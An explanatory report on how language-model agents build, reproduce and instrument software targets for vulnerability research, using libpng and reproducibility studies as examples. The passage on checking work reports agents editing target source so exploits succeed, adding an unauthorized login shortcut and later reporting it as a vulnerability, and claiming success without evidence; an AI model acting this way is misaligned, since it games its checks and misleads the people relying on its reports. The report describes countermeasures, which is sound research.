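# Language models for building, reproducing and instrumenting vulnerability research targets

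## The work that comes before looking for bugs

Vulnerability research is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use, for example to crash a program, read its data or take over the computer it runs on. The program, library or device a researcher studies is called the target. Before the search can start, the researcher needs a build of the right version, a copy running on a machine they control, and ways to feed it inputs, see failures and inspect its internal state. In teams that divide the work by skill, someone other than the bug hunter can do this setup labor. Since about 2025, researchers have been giving more of it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

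The open-source library libpng is simple enough to follow through all five. Programs use it to turn PNG image files into pixels. Code that reads a file format is called a parser, and parsers are common targets because the files they read often come from strangers. In November 2025, a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025) carried a notice of four memory bugs in libpng. One of them is listed as CVE-2025-65018 in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Debian's *CVE-2025-65018*, a page in that Linux distribution's security tracker, describes a heap buffer overflow, in which libpng writes data past the end of the block of memory that should hold it. The bug affects versions 1.6.0 to 1.6.50 and occurs only when the image stores 16 bits per color channel, the image is interlaced (stored in several passes, so that a coarse picture can appear before the whole file has loaded),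 and the program calling libpng has asked for 8-bit output.

### Getting a build and a running copy

A build turns source code into a program that can run, using the right compiler, libraries and settings. Building libpng takes only a few steps. According to its installation notes, zlib, a compression library, must be installed first. The researcher then runs a configuration script, compiles with `make` and runs the project's tests with `make check`. If zlib is missing, the build stops with an error, and the researcher installs it and tries again.

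Larger projects need many such libraries, and the error message does not always name the package to install. *MEnvAgent* (2026), which looked at failed attempts by language models to set up C and C++ projects, found that package names vary so much between Linux systems that the models often could not work out the right package from a linker error. Compilation ran out of memory in 22% of the failures, and unusual build systems accounted for 20%. These problems get worse as software ages. *ARVO* (2026), a collection of vulnerabilities that researchers can rebuild from source, describes how reproducibility declines as build environments and dependencies change. Mu, Cuevas and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities*, had this problem with a 2011 flaw in the programming language PHP. Their operating system came with a newer release of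 an XML library, whose changes made PHP's installation fail.

Researchers have to use exactly the right version of the target. The repair for CVE-2025-65018 introduced a new bug in libpng 1.6.51 to 1.6.53 that reads past the end of a buffer, according to a notice on Openwall (2026). Like the old bug, it is triggered by an interlaced 16-bit image with 8-bit output, but it also requires an unusual spacing between rows in memory. A researcher who used 1.6.52 by accident could get a failure from much the same image and take it for the old bug.

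The version number also doesn't always show whether a program is vulnerable. Linux distributions often patch a security hole without moving to the newer release, so a packaged copy of libpng with an old version number may already contain the fix. Mu and colleagues found the opposite problem in coreutils, the set of basic Linux commands. A report listed coreutils 8.6 as vulnerable, but the flaws existed only in a patch added by the SUSE distribution, so they did not trigger on Ubuntu.

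Reports also seldom record build options. One PHP flaw in the same study involves a graphics library that PHP leaves out unless it is built with `--with-gd`. Without that option, the test ends in an error about an undefined function. A flaw in the file server ProFTPD likewise needs `--enable-ctrls`. An analyst who does not know this may spend a long time examining the input file when the problem is in the build. The Linux kernel has thousands of options, and its configuration step can silently switch off an option that a researcher has switched on if it conflicts with other settings. *Inferring 1-Minimal Trigger Configurations for Assessing Linux Kernel CVE Triggerability* (2026) therefore accepts an option as a prerequisite only if it is still on after that step.

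After building a target, a researcher still has to get it running. A library such as libpng needs a program to call it. A web server needs a configuration file and perhaps a database. Firmware, the software shipped inside a device such as a router or camera, depends on the device's own chips, which a researcher who has only downloaded an update file does not have. One way around this is rehosting, which means running the firmware in an emulator on an ordinary computer. The emulator has to imitate whatever chips the firmware tries to use.

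Sometimes nobody can get the vulnerable software to run. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025), participants failed to reproduce 32 of 150 sampled vulnerabilities even after a second, more determined effort. The environment was the obstacle in 22 of those 32. Six cases involved closed-source software that participants could not deploy, and eight involved open-source software whose vulnerable version was no longer available.

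### Inputs, failures and internal state

To feed images to libpng, the researcher writes a harness, a small program that passes chosen inputs to one part of a target so that a computer can test that part automatically. The harness might pass a block of bytes to libpng's simplified reading functions and request 8-bit output. CVE-2025-65018 occurs only with 8-bit output, so a harness that requested 16-bit output would not trigger it, even with images crafted to do so.

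So a bug report can be accurate and still useless. A proof of concept is an input or script that shows a vulnerability exists by triggering it. For libpng, it would be an image file. The trigger method is how to use that file, including which function to call and which output format to request. Reproducing a vulnerability means making it occur again in a controlled copy of the affected software, which requires both the file and the method. The libpng bug is well documented. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2025-65018* (2025), links to the patch, the developers' discussion and the security advisory. Older reports often give much less detail. In one report on the GNU assembler that Mu and colleagues studied, the supplied proof of concept only generated a C file, which the analysts had to translate into assembly language before they could give it to the assembler.

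The same harness can be used to look for unknown bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on very many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. According to Fuchsia's *fuzz testing*, a guide for developers on Google's Fuchsia operating system, the researcher provides the harness and, optionally, a corpus of starting files. A fuzzing engine alters those files, records which alterations cause new parts of the code to run, and generates further inputs from them. After fuzzing, the harness can also replay a single file. The *Glossary* of OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, lists reproducing bug reports among a harness's uses.

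Fuzzing and reproduction both depend on detecting failures. If libpng writes a few bytes too far, the bytes may land in unused memory, and the program exits normally. A sanitizer is a compiler feature that stops a program with a report when it misuses memory. AddressSanitizer, a common one, needs one extra compiler flag. The program then typically runs at about half its normal speed, according to *AddressSanitizer*, the manual page from LLVM, which develops the tool. At the first error, the program prints a message and exits with a non-zero code, the conventional sign of failure. The message gives the type of error, whether the program was reading or writing, the line of source code, and where the program had allocated the memory. These details distinguish the 2025 libpng bug, a write, from the faulty read that its fix introduced. Software can sort failures by the same information. ClusterFuzz,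 the system on which OSS-Fuzz runs, recognizes duplicates by a signature derived from the chain of function calls at the crash, according to ClusterFuzz's *Glossary*.

To use AddressSanitizer, the researcher has to recompile both libpng and the harness with the flag, because the sanitizer misses most errors in code compiled without the flag. AddressSanitizer also does not support static linking, which copies libraries into one self-contained executable, so a project that uses static linking has to be changed first.

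A sanitizer report shows where the program misused memory, which may be some distance from the programmer's mistake. To trace the error back to that mistake, the researcher needs instrumentation, which means tools that record what a program does while it runs, such as debugger scripts, sanitizers and traces. With libpng, a debugger could pause the program in `png_combine_row`, the function where the overflow happens, and print the width of the row next to the size of the buffer. This fails if the build has discarded the information that connects machine code to source lines, or if the compiler has merged functions to gain speed, and the researcher then has to rebuild with different settings. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) mentions heavier analysis tools that need the target in a compiler's intermediate code, a database of the compile commands, or a running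 Java virtual machine.

### What the work cost people

Mu and colleagues also measured how long this work takes by hand. Five analysts, all experienced with memory errors, set out to reproduce 368 memory-error vulnerabilities in Linux software, reported between 2001 and 2017. Of these, 291 had a CVE number. The work took 3,600 person-hours, or about 9.8 hours per vulnerability.

The 9.8-hour average covers several attempts at each vulnerability and combines many fairly quick cases with a large minority of slow ones, so it is not the time needed for one quick attempt or for a typical case. The study was a controlled experiment on the quality of bug reports, so the analysts attempted the same vulnerability several times. They worked from one website's information alone, then from another's, then from the five most-cited websites together, and finally from every reference they could find. This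 first round took about 1,600 hours over 1,504 experiments. A vulnerability with a CVE number went through roughly five experiments, which together took about five hours. The analysts spent the remaining 2,000 hours on the 166 vulnerabilities they had not managed to reproduce, about 12 hours each.

In the first round, the analysts could use only the collected reports and common sense, which the study defined as a list of default settings. If a report didn't name an operating system, they used a Linux release from about the year of the report. If it didn't give build options, they used the standard commands. A missing software version or proof of concept counted as a failure. They reproduced 202 of the 368 vulnerabilities, or 54.9%. When they used reports from only one website, the success rate was between 4.5% and 43.8%, depending on the site.

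In the second round, the analysts could use any method they liked. They debugged, edited source code, tried other operating systems and searched the web, and they reproduced another 151 vulnerabilities, which brought the total to 95.9%. None of the five analysts could reproduce the remaining 15. Later papers sometimes mix up figures from the two rounds. *NICE* (2026), for example, reports that the 54.9% took more than 3,600 hours, but the analysts reached it in about 1,600.

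The study also counted what the reports left out, even after the analysts had pooled every source, and in how many of the cases they eventually solved the default setting had been wrong:

| Information | Missing from reports (of 368) | Solved cases where the default failed |
|---|---|---|
| Installation options | 350 (95.1%) | 43 |
| Software configuration | 323 (87.7%) | 6 |
| How to verify the failure | 132 (35.8%) | 0 |
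| Trigger method | 97 (26.4%) | 74 |
| Operating system | 84 (22.8%) | 4 |
| Proof-of-concept file | 43 (11.7%) | 38 |
| Software version | 1 (0.3%) | 1 |

The most common gap was the installation options, which nearly every report omitted, including 195 of the 202 that the analysts reproduced in the first round. This did comparatively little damage because the standard build is usually good enough. A missing trigger method was much rarer but a much bigger problem, affecting 83 of the 166 first-round failures and 14 of the successes. All 43 cases without a proof of concept also failed, but the study's own rule guaranteed that. Where reports did include a proof of concept, the analysts had to correct errors in 33 of the files.

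The analysts recovered 68 of the 74 trigger methods by reading reports of other bugs in the same software or of similar types of vulnerability. They mostly had to work out build options and operating systems by manual debugging. In the first round, they found that setting up the environment and compiling with the correct options took the most time.

These figures are for skilled people working on open-source Linux software and include no device firmware, so any comparison with the reproduction rates of today's agents has to allow for that. They also leave out much of what a researcher needs to look for new bugs. The analysts counted a plain crash as success, and in the first round they added only the compiler flags needed for installation, so they had no sanitizers. Nobody had to write a fuzzing harness. The 9.8 hours also includes some work that a researcher starting on an unfamiliar target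 would not have to do, such as repeating an attempt with a different website's report.

### Why the work suits an agent

Ordinary software has automated parts of setup for decades. Package managers, for example, install the dependencies a project declares. But projects often leave some out, and as *EnvPilot* (2026) points out, somebody then has to interpret the setup failure, work out what is missing and repair the script, usually more than once.

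An agent is a language model that runs commands in a loop, reading the results to decide the next step. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, used to get the code behind published security papers running. The model receives the paper, the code and its documentation, along with a command line inside a container, which is isolated from the rest of the machine. It writes a command, ordinary software runs the command and returns the printed output, and the model diagnoses any error and writes another command. The loop ends when the code runs or when the model reports that it can do no more, in which case a human expert gets a list of the problems. With libpng, the build would fail because zlib was missing, the model would install zlib, and the next attempt would get further. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, recommends this approach for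 problems that have clear success criteria and need a lot of tedious trial and error. Setup fits that description. Compilers and sanitizers print their errors as text, which the model can read, and it can test the result with a command such as `make check`, which either passes or fails.

How much we can conclude from a pass depends on the test. A project can compile without errors and still not start. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades setups on three levels instead of pass or fail, and the highest level requires the project's main program to run successfully. Reproduction is harder to judge from printed output, because a proof of concept that does not work often produces no error. Mu and colleagues describe analysts who had no crash and no good way of knowing whether the operating system, the trigger method or the file was to blame, so they worked through the possible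 combinations by hand. In 2018, Mu and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone would fully automate this process. An agent can try the combinations faster than a person, but it also has no error message to narrow them down.

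## Three views of what saving this work is worth

Security researchers disagree about how much they gain by having an agent do the setup. Some see setup as the main obstacle to testing a target, and think an agent that handles it lets them test software and devices that nobody has examined closely. Others think setup matters less than it used to, because current models find bugs by reading source code. A third view is that the hours researchers used to spend fixing builds now go into supervising agents, checking that the test copy behaves like the original, and verifying the results.

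One person can hold more than one of these views. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, wrote an essay in March 2026 with points that support each of them.

### Setup as the bottleneck

People who have to check other people's bug reports make this case most directly. Hugo Guillaume and Hedi Sfaxi, engineers at the security startup Konvu, made it in a November 2026 talk at a conference of OWASP, a nonprofit that works on application security. In the talk's abstract, Guillaume (2026) writes that a plausible report gives the part of the application to attack, the data to send and perhaps a ready-made command. It leaves out which old version to install, which plugin to switch on, what records the database needs and how the login has to work. The container image for the application may also be broken. Security teams lose an afternoon to these problems,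 or they skip the test and argue about whether the report is true.

Guillaume says most public proofs of concept don't work as published, almost always because of the environment rather than the exploit. Even agents that can write an exploit fail to trigger the bug, because nobody has set up the target correctly. Guillaume cites unnamed recent research for this, but published counts only partly support the claim about the environment. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, the environment was the reason for most of the cases that participants never reproduced. In Mu and colleagues' 2018 study, however, the default settings failed more often on the trigger method than on the installation options. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since Guillaume's list of missing details includes an undocumented request header, which Mu and colleagues would probably have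 put under trigger method. Web applications also need more setup than most of the Linux programs in that study, because the database, user accounts and plugins all have to be in the right state.

Guillaume built an open-source tool to do this work. It takes a report, starts the target, and repairs the deployment when the application doesn't behave as its documentation describes. Then it runs the exploit. A web server can return its normal success code to an attack that did nothing, and an agent can report success without evidence, so a separate check outside the attacking agent has to find a change on the side of the victim or the target. The demonstration uses open-source applications with published CVEs and includes a case in which the tool does not confirm success. Sfaxi works on Konvu's product for reproducing exploits, so the company has a stake in the claim that setup is the hard part.

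If setup work stops people from testing software, then removing that work should change what they test. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Ptacek (2026) explains that much software has gone unexamined because the best researchers go where the rewards are, which often means browsers. They will even learn how font libraries arrange memory because that helps them break into a browser. They don't make the same effort for a printer, and nobody has ever run a fuzzer on some important parts of unglamorous products. Ptacek expects agents to make expert attention abundant. Researchers and attackers would then stop choosing targets carefully and aim at everything, including databases, routers and printers. Regional banks and hospital chains run systems like these, and someone may have to drive to the device to install a fix.

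The scarce resource in this argument is attention, and setup is only one of the things that use it up. Ptacek writes in the essay that researchers have spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on "giant, time-consuming jigsaw puzzles". The 80% refers to vulnerability research in general, including work like learning the font code, not builds specifically. It is also an experienced researcher's impression, not a measurement, so we can't use it to estimate how much time agents save on setup.

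Ptacek connects setup to the choice of targets more directly in Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf* (2026), a June episode of a podcast that Ptacek co-hosts. One example is side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as how long a computer takes to answer. To test for them across the internet, Ptacek would once have needed a lot of study and trial and error just to prepare the test equipment, but can now send an agent to do it. Another example is devices that communicate by radio. Teams used to start these projects hoping to use a software-defined radio, which handles the signal in software. Getting the device's protocol to work that way was so hard that they ended up opening the hardware to look for a wired connection. Ptacek thinks an agent might now manage the radio work, but gives no example of one doing so.

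The guest on that episode, Michał Zalewski, wrote American Fuzzy Lop, one of the most widely used fuzzers. He recalls that onboarding open-source projects was a major bottleneck in large-scale fuzzing. The people running the fuzzers often had to instrument the code themselves, connect the fuzzer in the right place and make sure it exercised the right functions. Zalewski also works on embedded electronics as a hobby and expects language models to find many vulnerabilities there. He doesn't see this as a new kind of event, because researchers have often examined neglected hardware and found many flaws. He also points out that attackers mostly get into companies by routes other than unknown bugs, so opening many more targets to research could matter less for security than it does for researchers.

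### Finding bugs by reading source

Ptacek's essay also contains an argument that setup is losing importance, based on the work of Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. After Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 500 serious vulnerabilities, Ptacek asked Carlini how the process worked.

As Ptacek recounts it, Carlini downloads a project's source code and runs a short script that starts Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, once for every source file. Each prompt asks for an exploitable vulnerability and names that file as the place to start. The agent writes a report of what it finds. Carlini then gives each report to a new run of the agent, presents it as an outside report, and asks the agent to verify that the bug is exploitable. Ptacek puts the success rate of the whole process at almost 100%, but doesn't say how Carlini measured it.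 He adds that anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes.

Naming a different file each time divides up the work and also sends the model into the code by a different route. If Carlini ran the same prompt on the same project a hundred times, the model would do roughly the same thing each time. The model doesn't have to stay with the named file, and it sometimes finds a bug somewhere else.

Ptacek had imagined that a security agent would need many analysis tools, such as code indexers, fuzzers and programs that record what the target does at runtime. Carlini skipped them and had the model find the bugs directly. Ptacek compares this to the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that AI methods built on human expertise are repeatedly outperformed by methods that use more data and computing power. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Finds Vulns You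 Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), Carlini gives an example from outside security. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 40% on a research benchmark when it used the control software that the benchmark's makers had written for it. When Carlini replaced that software with Claude Code, the score rose to about 92%. Researchers who spend months building elaborate tools for today's model may find that the next model doesn't need them.

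The kinds of bugs found are better evidence for this view than their number. Some file formats and protocols include a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the data, and programs reject any input whose checksum is wrong. A fuzzer that alters bytes mostly at random rarely gets the checksum right, so it rarely reaches the code behind the check. According to Carlini, the model reads the code, works out what input would cause the failure, and writes a few lines of Python to compute the matching checksum. It also found a bug in about 20-year-old code in the video software FFmpeg that occurs only when a video contains 65,535 frames. Even with a good build, harness and sanitizer, a fuzzer could have missed that bug for all of that time.

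Ptacek extends the argument to closed-source software. Researchers have long used tools that turn a compiled program back into something like source code, and agents can use those tools or read the machine instructions directly. If that works well enough, a researcher could look for bugs in a router's firmware without first getting it to run.

Some people doubt that the models understand what they read. In *Vulnerability research is cooked*, a Hacker News discussion opened by pedro84 (2026), a commenter called m132 reviewed the cases Anthropic had published and argued that the agents' analysis of the code had failed each time. In m132's view, they succeeded by looking for patterns they knew from earlier fixes or common mistakes. Carlini agrees that the models search a project's history for old vulnerabilities and generalize from them, but this doesn't explain every find. *Claude Code Found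 a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux's network file system that appears only when two clients compete for the same file. The model had to work it out from the rules of the protocol.

Carlini's targets also came with more of the setup done than the essay suggests, which is a bigger problem for this view. On the podcast, Carlini explains that the 500 vulnerabilities came mostly from an earlier project on OSS-Fuzz, where other people had set up a build and a fuzzing harness for each piece of software years before. Carlini chose OSS-Fuzz so that nobody could dismiss the results as bugs in untested code. The model received a program already compiled with AddressSanitizer and had to find an input that made the sanitizer report an error. For web applications, Carlini gave it a container with the application already running. One of Carlini's colleagues spent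 a couple of weeks preparing Firefox, although much of that work is reusable.

Carlini's results support the claim that once a target builds and runs, a capable model can find serious bugs in it mostly by reading code, without specialized analysis tools. They provide much less evidence about targets that nobody has managed to run, so they don't show that setup no longer matters.

The internet company Cloudflare had a similar experience with its own code. Its *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), where "harness" means the software that directs the agents, describes a system that searched 128 code repositories. Cloudflare's engineers had connected Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for suspicious patterns, but the bug-hunting agents never used it in a month of runs, preferring to read and run the code. This fits the view that models don't need the usual tools. However, Cloudflare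 also says that quality improved most when it gave the agents an isolated space in which they could compile pieces of the target and crash them.

The agents also repeatedly requested more setup. Cloudflare's system has a "wishlist" where agents can request what they lack, such as a build environment, a virtual machine or a configuration file from the live service. Agents wrote to it 25,472 times, more than they used any other tool. One requested a FreeBSD machine to confirm a proof of concept from start to finish. The total covers every kind of request, so it doesn't show how often a missing build was the obstacle. But agents would have had little reason to make these requests if they could do the whole job by reading.

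### Work that moves instead of disappearing

In *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, Jericho (2026), who writes about vulnerability data, accepts the direction of Ptacek's forecast but argues that nobody gets these results by installing a program and typing a few simple prompts. In Jericho's view, someone first has to spend considerable time teaching the system which types of bug to look for, how to tell whether a user can reach the faulty code, and how to verify the result. Carlini's account contradicts part of this. The prompt for web applications did not specify any types of bug, and the model was the one Anthropic sells to everyone. Jericho's own counterexample is a test in which ChatGPT invented both the vulnerabilities and the files that contained them, but that test was a couple of years old and is weak evidence about models from 2026. Jericho's more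 general point about preparation is better supported, since a lot of it had gone into Carlini's targets.

*Vulnerability Research Isn't Cooked*, another reply to Ptacek, by The Reformed Analyst, argues that security teams already had more findings than they could handle. When agents find bugs faster, people's work shifts from identifying problems to validating and ranking them, and the backlog remains. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the Go programming language, describes the same shift for people who receive vulnerability reports. He says the bottleneck is now working out which possible issues are real, rather than finding them.

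By the spring of 2026, Carlini had several hundred Linux kernel crashes that the kernel's developers hadn't seen, because Carlini hadn't had time to check them and didn't want to send false reports. Anthropic has a larger backlog. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its search for bugs in important software, a newer model called Claude Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical in open-source projects. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them, starting by reproducing each bug, and 90.6% of those were real. Nobody had assessed the other 4,450 or so.

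These backlogs are good evidence that checking has become the slow step, but they don't show that researchers spend the setup hours they save on checking. The backlogs grew because models find more bugs. A researcher with only a few findings could save days on the build and have little extra to verify. There is some more specific evidence that labor moves from setup to checking.

When a Cloudflare agent writes to the wishlist, a person often has to supply the missing machine or file, after which the system runs the task again. The agent has taken over the trial and error, leaving the person to supervise and handle exceptions. Cloudflare has started to automate part of that supervision by having a coding agent read the logs after a run and rebuild the container.

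Judging whether a copy resembles the real system is harder to automate. *Claude + Humans vs nginx* (2026), by the security firm Calif, describes the firm's work with Claude on a bug in the web server nginx. Claude kept producing demonstrations that worked but depended on settings few real servers would have. The researchers suggest that nobody had told the model the difference between a container they had built themselves and a server that someone else runs. Claude could test ideas faster than they could, but they had to ask which conditions were realistic. *How vulnerability validation is resisting commoditisation*, an article on the news site teiss, similarly says that a tool can rerun a check, but that choosing the conditions that matter and deciding whether the test system reflects the live one are not mechanical.

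Agents also create checking work by interfering with their own test copies. Cloudflare found that an agent will edit the target's source code to make its exploit work, then report the bug it has just created. Carlini describes this happening more slowly, over a long session. Early on, the model adds debugging code that lets it log in without permission. Hours later, after the software has condensed the conversation several times to save space, it comes across that code and reports it as a vulnerability. Cloudflare and Carlini both solve this by running the result against a clean copy. For memory bugs, Carlini uses a separate virtual machine with an AddressSanitizer build, and a report counts only if the same input crashes that build too. With this method, Anthropic sent Mozilla 122 crashing inputs for Firefox, and Mozilla confirmed that all were bugs. The verification took little human judgment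 but required another working build of the target.

An attack can work in a test without revealing a real vulnerability. In *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, a small trial from early 2026, a computer scientist told Claude to look for vulnerabilities in programs on a Mac and to test each one before reporting it. Claude tested an attack on a small Perl script, and it worked. But the attack required control of a setting that determines where Perl loads its code from, and anyone with that control can already run any code they like. Models have improved a lot since then, but in June Cloudflare was still seeing tests that showed only that a function for running commands runs commands. Cloudflare now requires each agent to state who the attacker is and what boundary the attack crosses before it can file a report.

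An old friend of Ptacek's at a large vendor expects the advantage to stay with people who can use program-analysis tools and formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving how a program behaves. Their main disagreement was over whether agents will need such tools to do well, and Ptacek thinks they won't. If the friend is right, setup will stay valuable and may become more so, because the heavier analysis tools need the target in special forms that are harder to produce than an ordinary build. Cloudflare's unused Semgrep is only weak evidence against the friend's view, because Semgrep searches source code for patterns and doesn't prove how a program behaves.

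The friend also told Ptacek that layered defenses, such as sandboxes and hardened memory allocators, will keep exploits difficult even when bugs are easy to find. Jericho answers that this is probably about right for the most advanced memory bugs but wrong overall, because those defenses don't protect a website whose database accepts an attacker's commands. Jericho doesn't address the disagreement about tools.

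### The facts on which the views differ

Much of this disagreement is about testable facts. The hope of opening up neglected targets depends on whether agents can build software that needs obsolete compilers and libraries, and run firmware without the original device. Printers and routers are among Ptacek's main examples, and they are much harder to get running than the OSS-Fuzz projects behind most of Carlini's results. If agents can't get them running, people who need a running copy still won't be able to work on those targets, and progress will depend on how much can be found by reading the code alone.

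The next question is whether an agent that reports reproducing a bug has triggered that bug, rather than a different one or one it added itself. How much work moves to people depends on how often agents get this wrong and how easily a separate check can catch the error. The argument between Ptacek and the friend at the vendor depends partly on whether agents can also write useful debugger scripts and harnesses, and whether they find more bugs with them than by reading code.

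Even good results on all of these wouldn't show how much the savings are worth. An agent that works on a build overnight saves a researcher hours, but the project finishes earlier only if someone is ready to use the build in the morning and doesn't spend the day checking it. Researchers may also keep studying browsers after other targets become easy to set up. In Ptacek's own account, they chose browsers because those were valuable and prestigious, and easier setup wouldn't make printers valuable or prestigious.

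## Whether agents can get old and embedded code to build

Agents now build most well-maintained open-source C and C++ projects without help. Researchers have tested agents much less on old releases, and hardly at all on embedded code that needs a manufacturer's own compiler. The neglected printers and routers that Ptacek describes tend to contain both kinds of code.

### How an agent works through a build

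*RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure, which its tool divides among several agents. First, an agent lists the project's files and picks out those likely to explain the build, such as the README, the configuration script and the Makefile. Of the 148 C and C++ projects examined in *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025), 12 had no build instructions and 39 kept them outside the repository. That paper's own agent therefore follows links from the README, up to three at a time and for at most three rounds, stopping earlier if the model judges that it has enough information.

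Next, the agent chooses a base system, usually a container image with an operating system and a compiler. The age of this system matters because each Linux release comes with the compilers and libraries of its time. For C and C++, RepoLaunch offers Ubuntu 20.04, 22.04 and 24.04. Even the oldest of these, released in 2020, is 17 years newer than a program from 2003.

The agent then installs the dependencies and runs the build commands. If they fail, it reads the error, changes one thing and tries again, because trying several repairs at once makes it hard to tell which one helped. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *SETUPX* that a failed installation can cause package conflicts that a simple undo doesn't fix. Their agent takes a snapshot of the container before it tries a known fix, so if a repair seems to work but causes an error several steps later, the agent can restore the container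 to its state before the repair.

Retrying makes a large difference. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fully built 37.2% of the projects when it wrote all the build commands in one go, and 64.1% when it could see the errors and respond to them. GHCC, a fixed script that runs the standard commands for each build system it recognizes, built 10.1%.

Agents could often locate mistakes planted in READMEs but struggled to produce a working fix, according to *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2025). *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared what agents did after a command failed. In runs that eventually succeeded, they read the logs or changed the command 52.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% in runs that failed. Agents waited and repeated themselves more in the failed runs.

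Once the project compiles, a RepoLaunch agent runs the project's own tests. If most pass, a second agent reviews the results, including whether the tests of core functions passed. Li and colleagues had people inspect 100 builds that the second agent had approved, and two were incomplete.

Finally, RepoLaunch saves the container and reduces the command history, including failed attempts, to a short list of commands that rebuild the project. A vulnerability researcher needs this list almost as much as the build, because the target has to be compiled again with a sanitizer and perhaps again with a patch. In C and C++, RepoLaunch built 822 snapshots, some of them different versions of the same project, but produced working commands for rebuilding and testing only 710. A saved environment is also useful for building other releases of the same target. *MEnvAgent* looks for an environment that worked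 for a nearby version and changes only what the new version needs.

### A program from 2003

Suppose the target is an image viewer from 2003, written in C, that uses libpng. The viewer is invented, but its problems are common in software of that age.

The README's download link for libpng 1.2.5 points to a site that no longer exists. The agent searches the web and finds a copy in an archive of old releases. If anyone published a checksum for the original file, the agent should check the copy against it, because an unofficial mirror may hold a different or altered version.

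The compiler then stops at a call to a function that the source file never declares. Compilers in 2003 accepted such calls and assumed that the function returned an integer. GCC, the usual C compiler on Linux, still accepted them with a warning until version 14, released in 2024, made them errors. The agent can add the missing declaration, turn the error back into a warning with `-fpermissive`, or switch to an older compiler. A compiler from 2003 would accept the viewer's code but couldn't make the sanitizer build, because GCC has included AddressSanitizer only since version 4.8, from 2013. GCC 9, the standard compiler in Ubuntu 20.04, accepts the code and can make the sanitizer build.

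The agent might also skip the old download and install the libpng that comes with the operating system. In 2003, programs could read an image's width directly from libpng's internal data structures. Since version 1.5, libpng has hidden those structures, so the viewer no longer compiles. The agent can rewrite the viewer to use libpng's newer functions or build libpng 1.2 from source. If it builds the last 1.2 release because that one is easiest to find, the viewer will compile and display images. But libpng's developers fixed a serious buffer overflow in version 1.2.6, in 2004, so a researcher couldn't use this build to study that overflow.

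After an ordinary build, the agent deletes the compiled files and rebuilds libpng and the viewer with AddressSanitizer. Old Makefiles often contain fixed compiler options, so some files may compile without the sanitizer flag. The build may also compile a small helper program and run it to generate more source code. If the helper never frees its memory, AddressSanitizer's leak detector makes it exit with an error, which stops the build. The agent can switch off leak detection during the build. It should then check that the sanitizer works, for example by adding a deliberate overflow to a scratch copy and confirming that the program stops with a report.

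There is some evidence that models can handle ordinary builds of old code. *CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) gave 19 models 15 tasks, some of which involved the 2003 source code of GNU Coreutils. The hardest tasks took some agents 135 commands and 15 minutes. Willison (2025), in a note on the results also titled *CompileBench*, reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved every task within three attempts, and that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each solved 93%. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better. But Coreutils is one of the best-known C projects, and the published description of the benchmark doesn't mention sanitizer builds.

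### When a repair changes the bug

Repairing the undeclared function in the image viewer can add a bug. Suppose the function returns a pointer, which is a memory address. On the 32-bit computers common in 2003, pointers and integers were the same size, so the compiler's wrong assumption did no harm. On a 64-bit computer, the program keeps only half the address. If the agent silences the error with `-fpermissive`, the viewer may crash where the 32-bit original never did, and the researcher could mistake the crash for an old vulnerability.

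Adding the declaration fixes the crash. This is the right repair if the researcher wants to study the 32-bit program. But if a Linux distribution once compiled the same faulty code for 64-bit computers, the crash was a real bug in that package, and the agent has removed it.

A bug can disappear when a program is rebuilt, even if nobody edits the source. Image programs often multiply width by height to work out how much memory they need. On a 32-bit system, the result can be too large for its variable and wrap around to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The same result may fit in a 64-bit variable. To keep the bug, the agent has to build a 32-bit program, which also requires 32-bit copies of every library.

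A repair that is good programming can remove the vulnerability a researcher wants to study. The old C function `gets` reads a line of any length into a buffer of fixed size, so a long line can overflow it. The C standard dropped `gets` in 2011, and modern systems no longer declare it by default, so an agent has to do something about each call. The obvious replacement, `fgets`, makes the program compile, but it takes a length limit and so removes the overflow.

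Wang and colleagues describe a larger repair to SILT, a data storage system published in 2011. Its C++ code used parts of Intel's multithreading library that no longer exist. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the simpler errors but stopped without fixing the rest. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility file that recreated the old functions with modern ones, changed eight other source files, and produced a program that passed the benchmark's test. This is a success for someone who wants to run SILT, but a researcher looking for bugs in how its threads share data would have to be more careful, because the agent rewrote the operations that coordinate the threads.

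Li and colleagues left out RepoLaunch's file-editing tool in their main experiments so that agents wouldn't fix the bugs they were supposed to preserve. Agents built 78.9% of a set of 152 tasks without the editor and 84.9% with it. Leaving it out discourages edits but doesn't prevent them, since an agent can still change files from the command line. Some projects also can't be built without changing the source code, which was the case in 9.7% of RepoLaunch's failures on C and C++.

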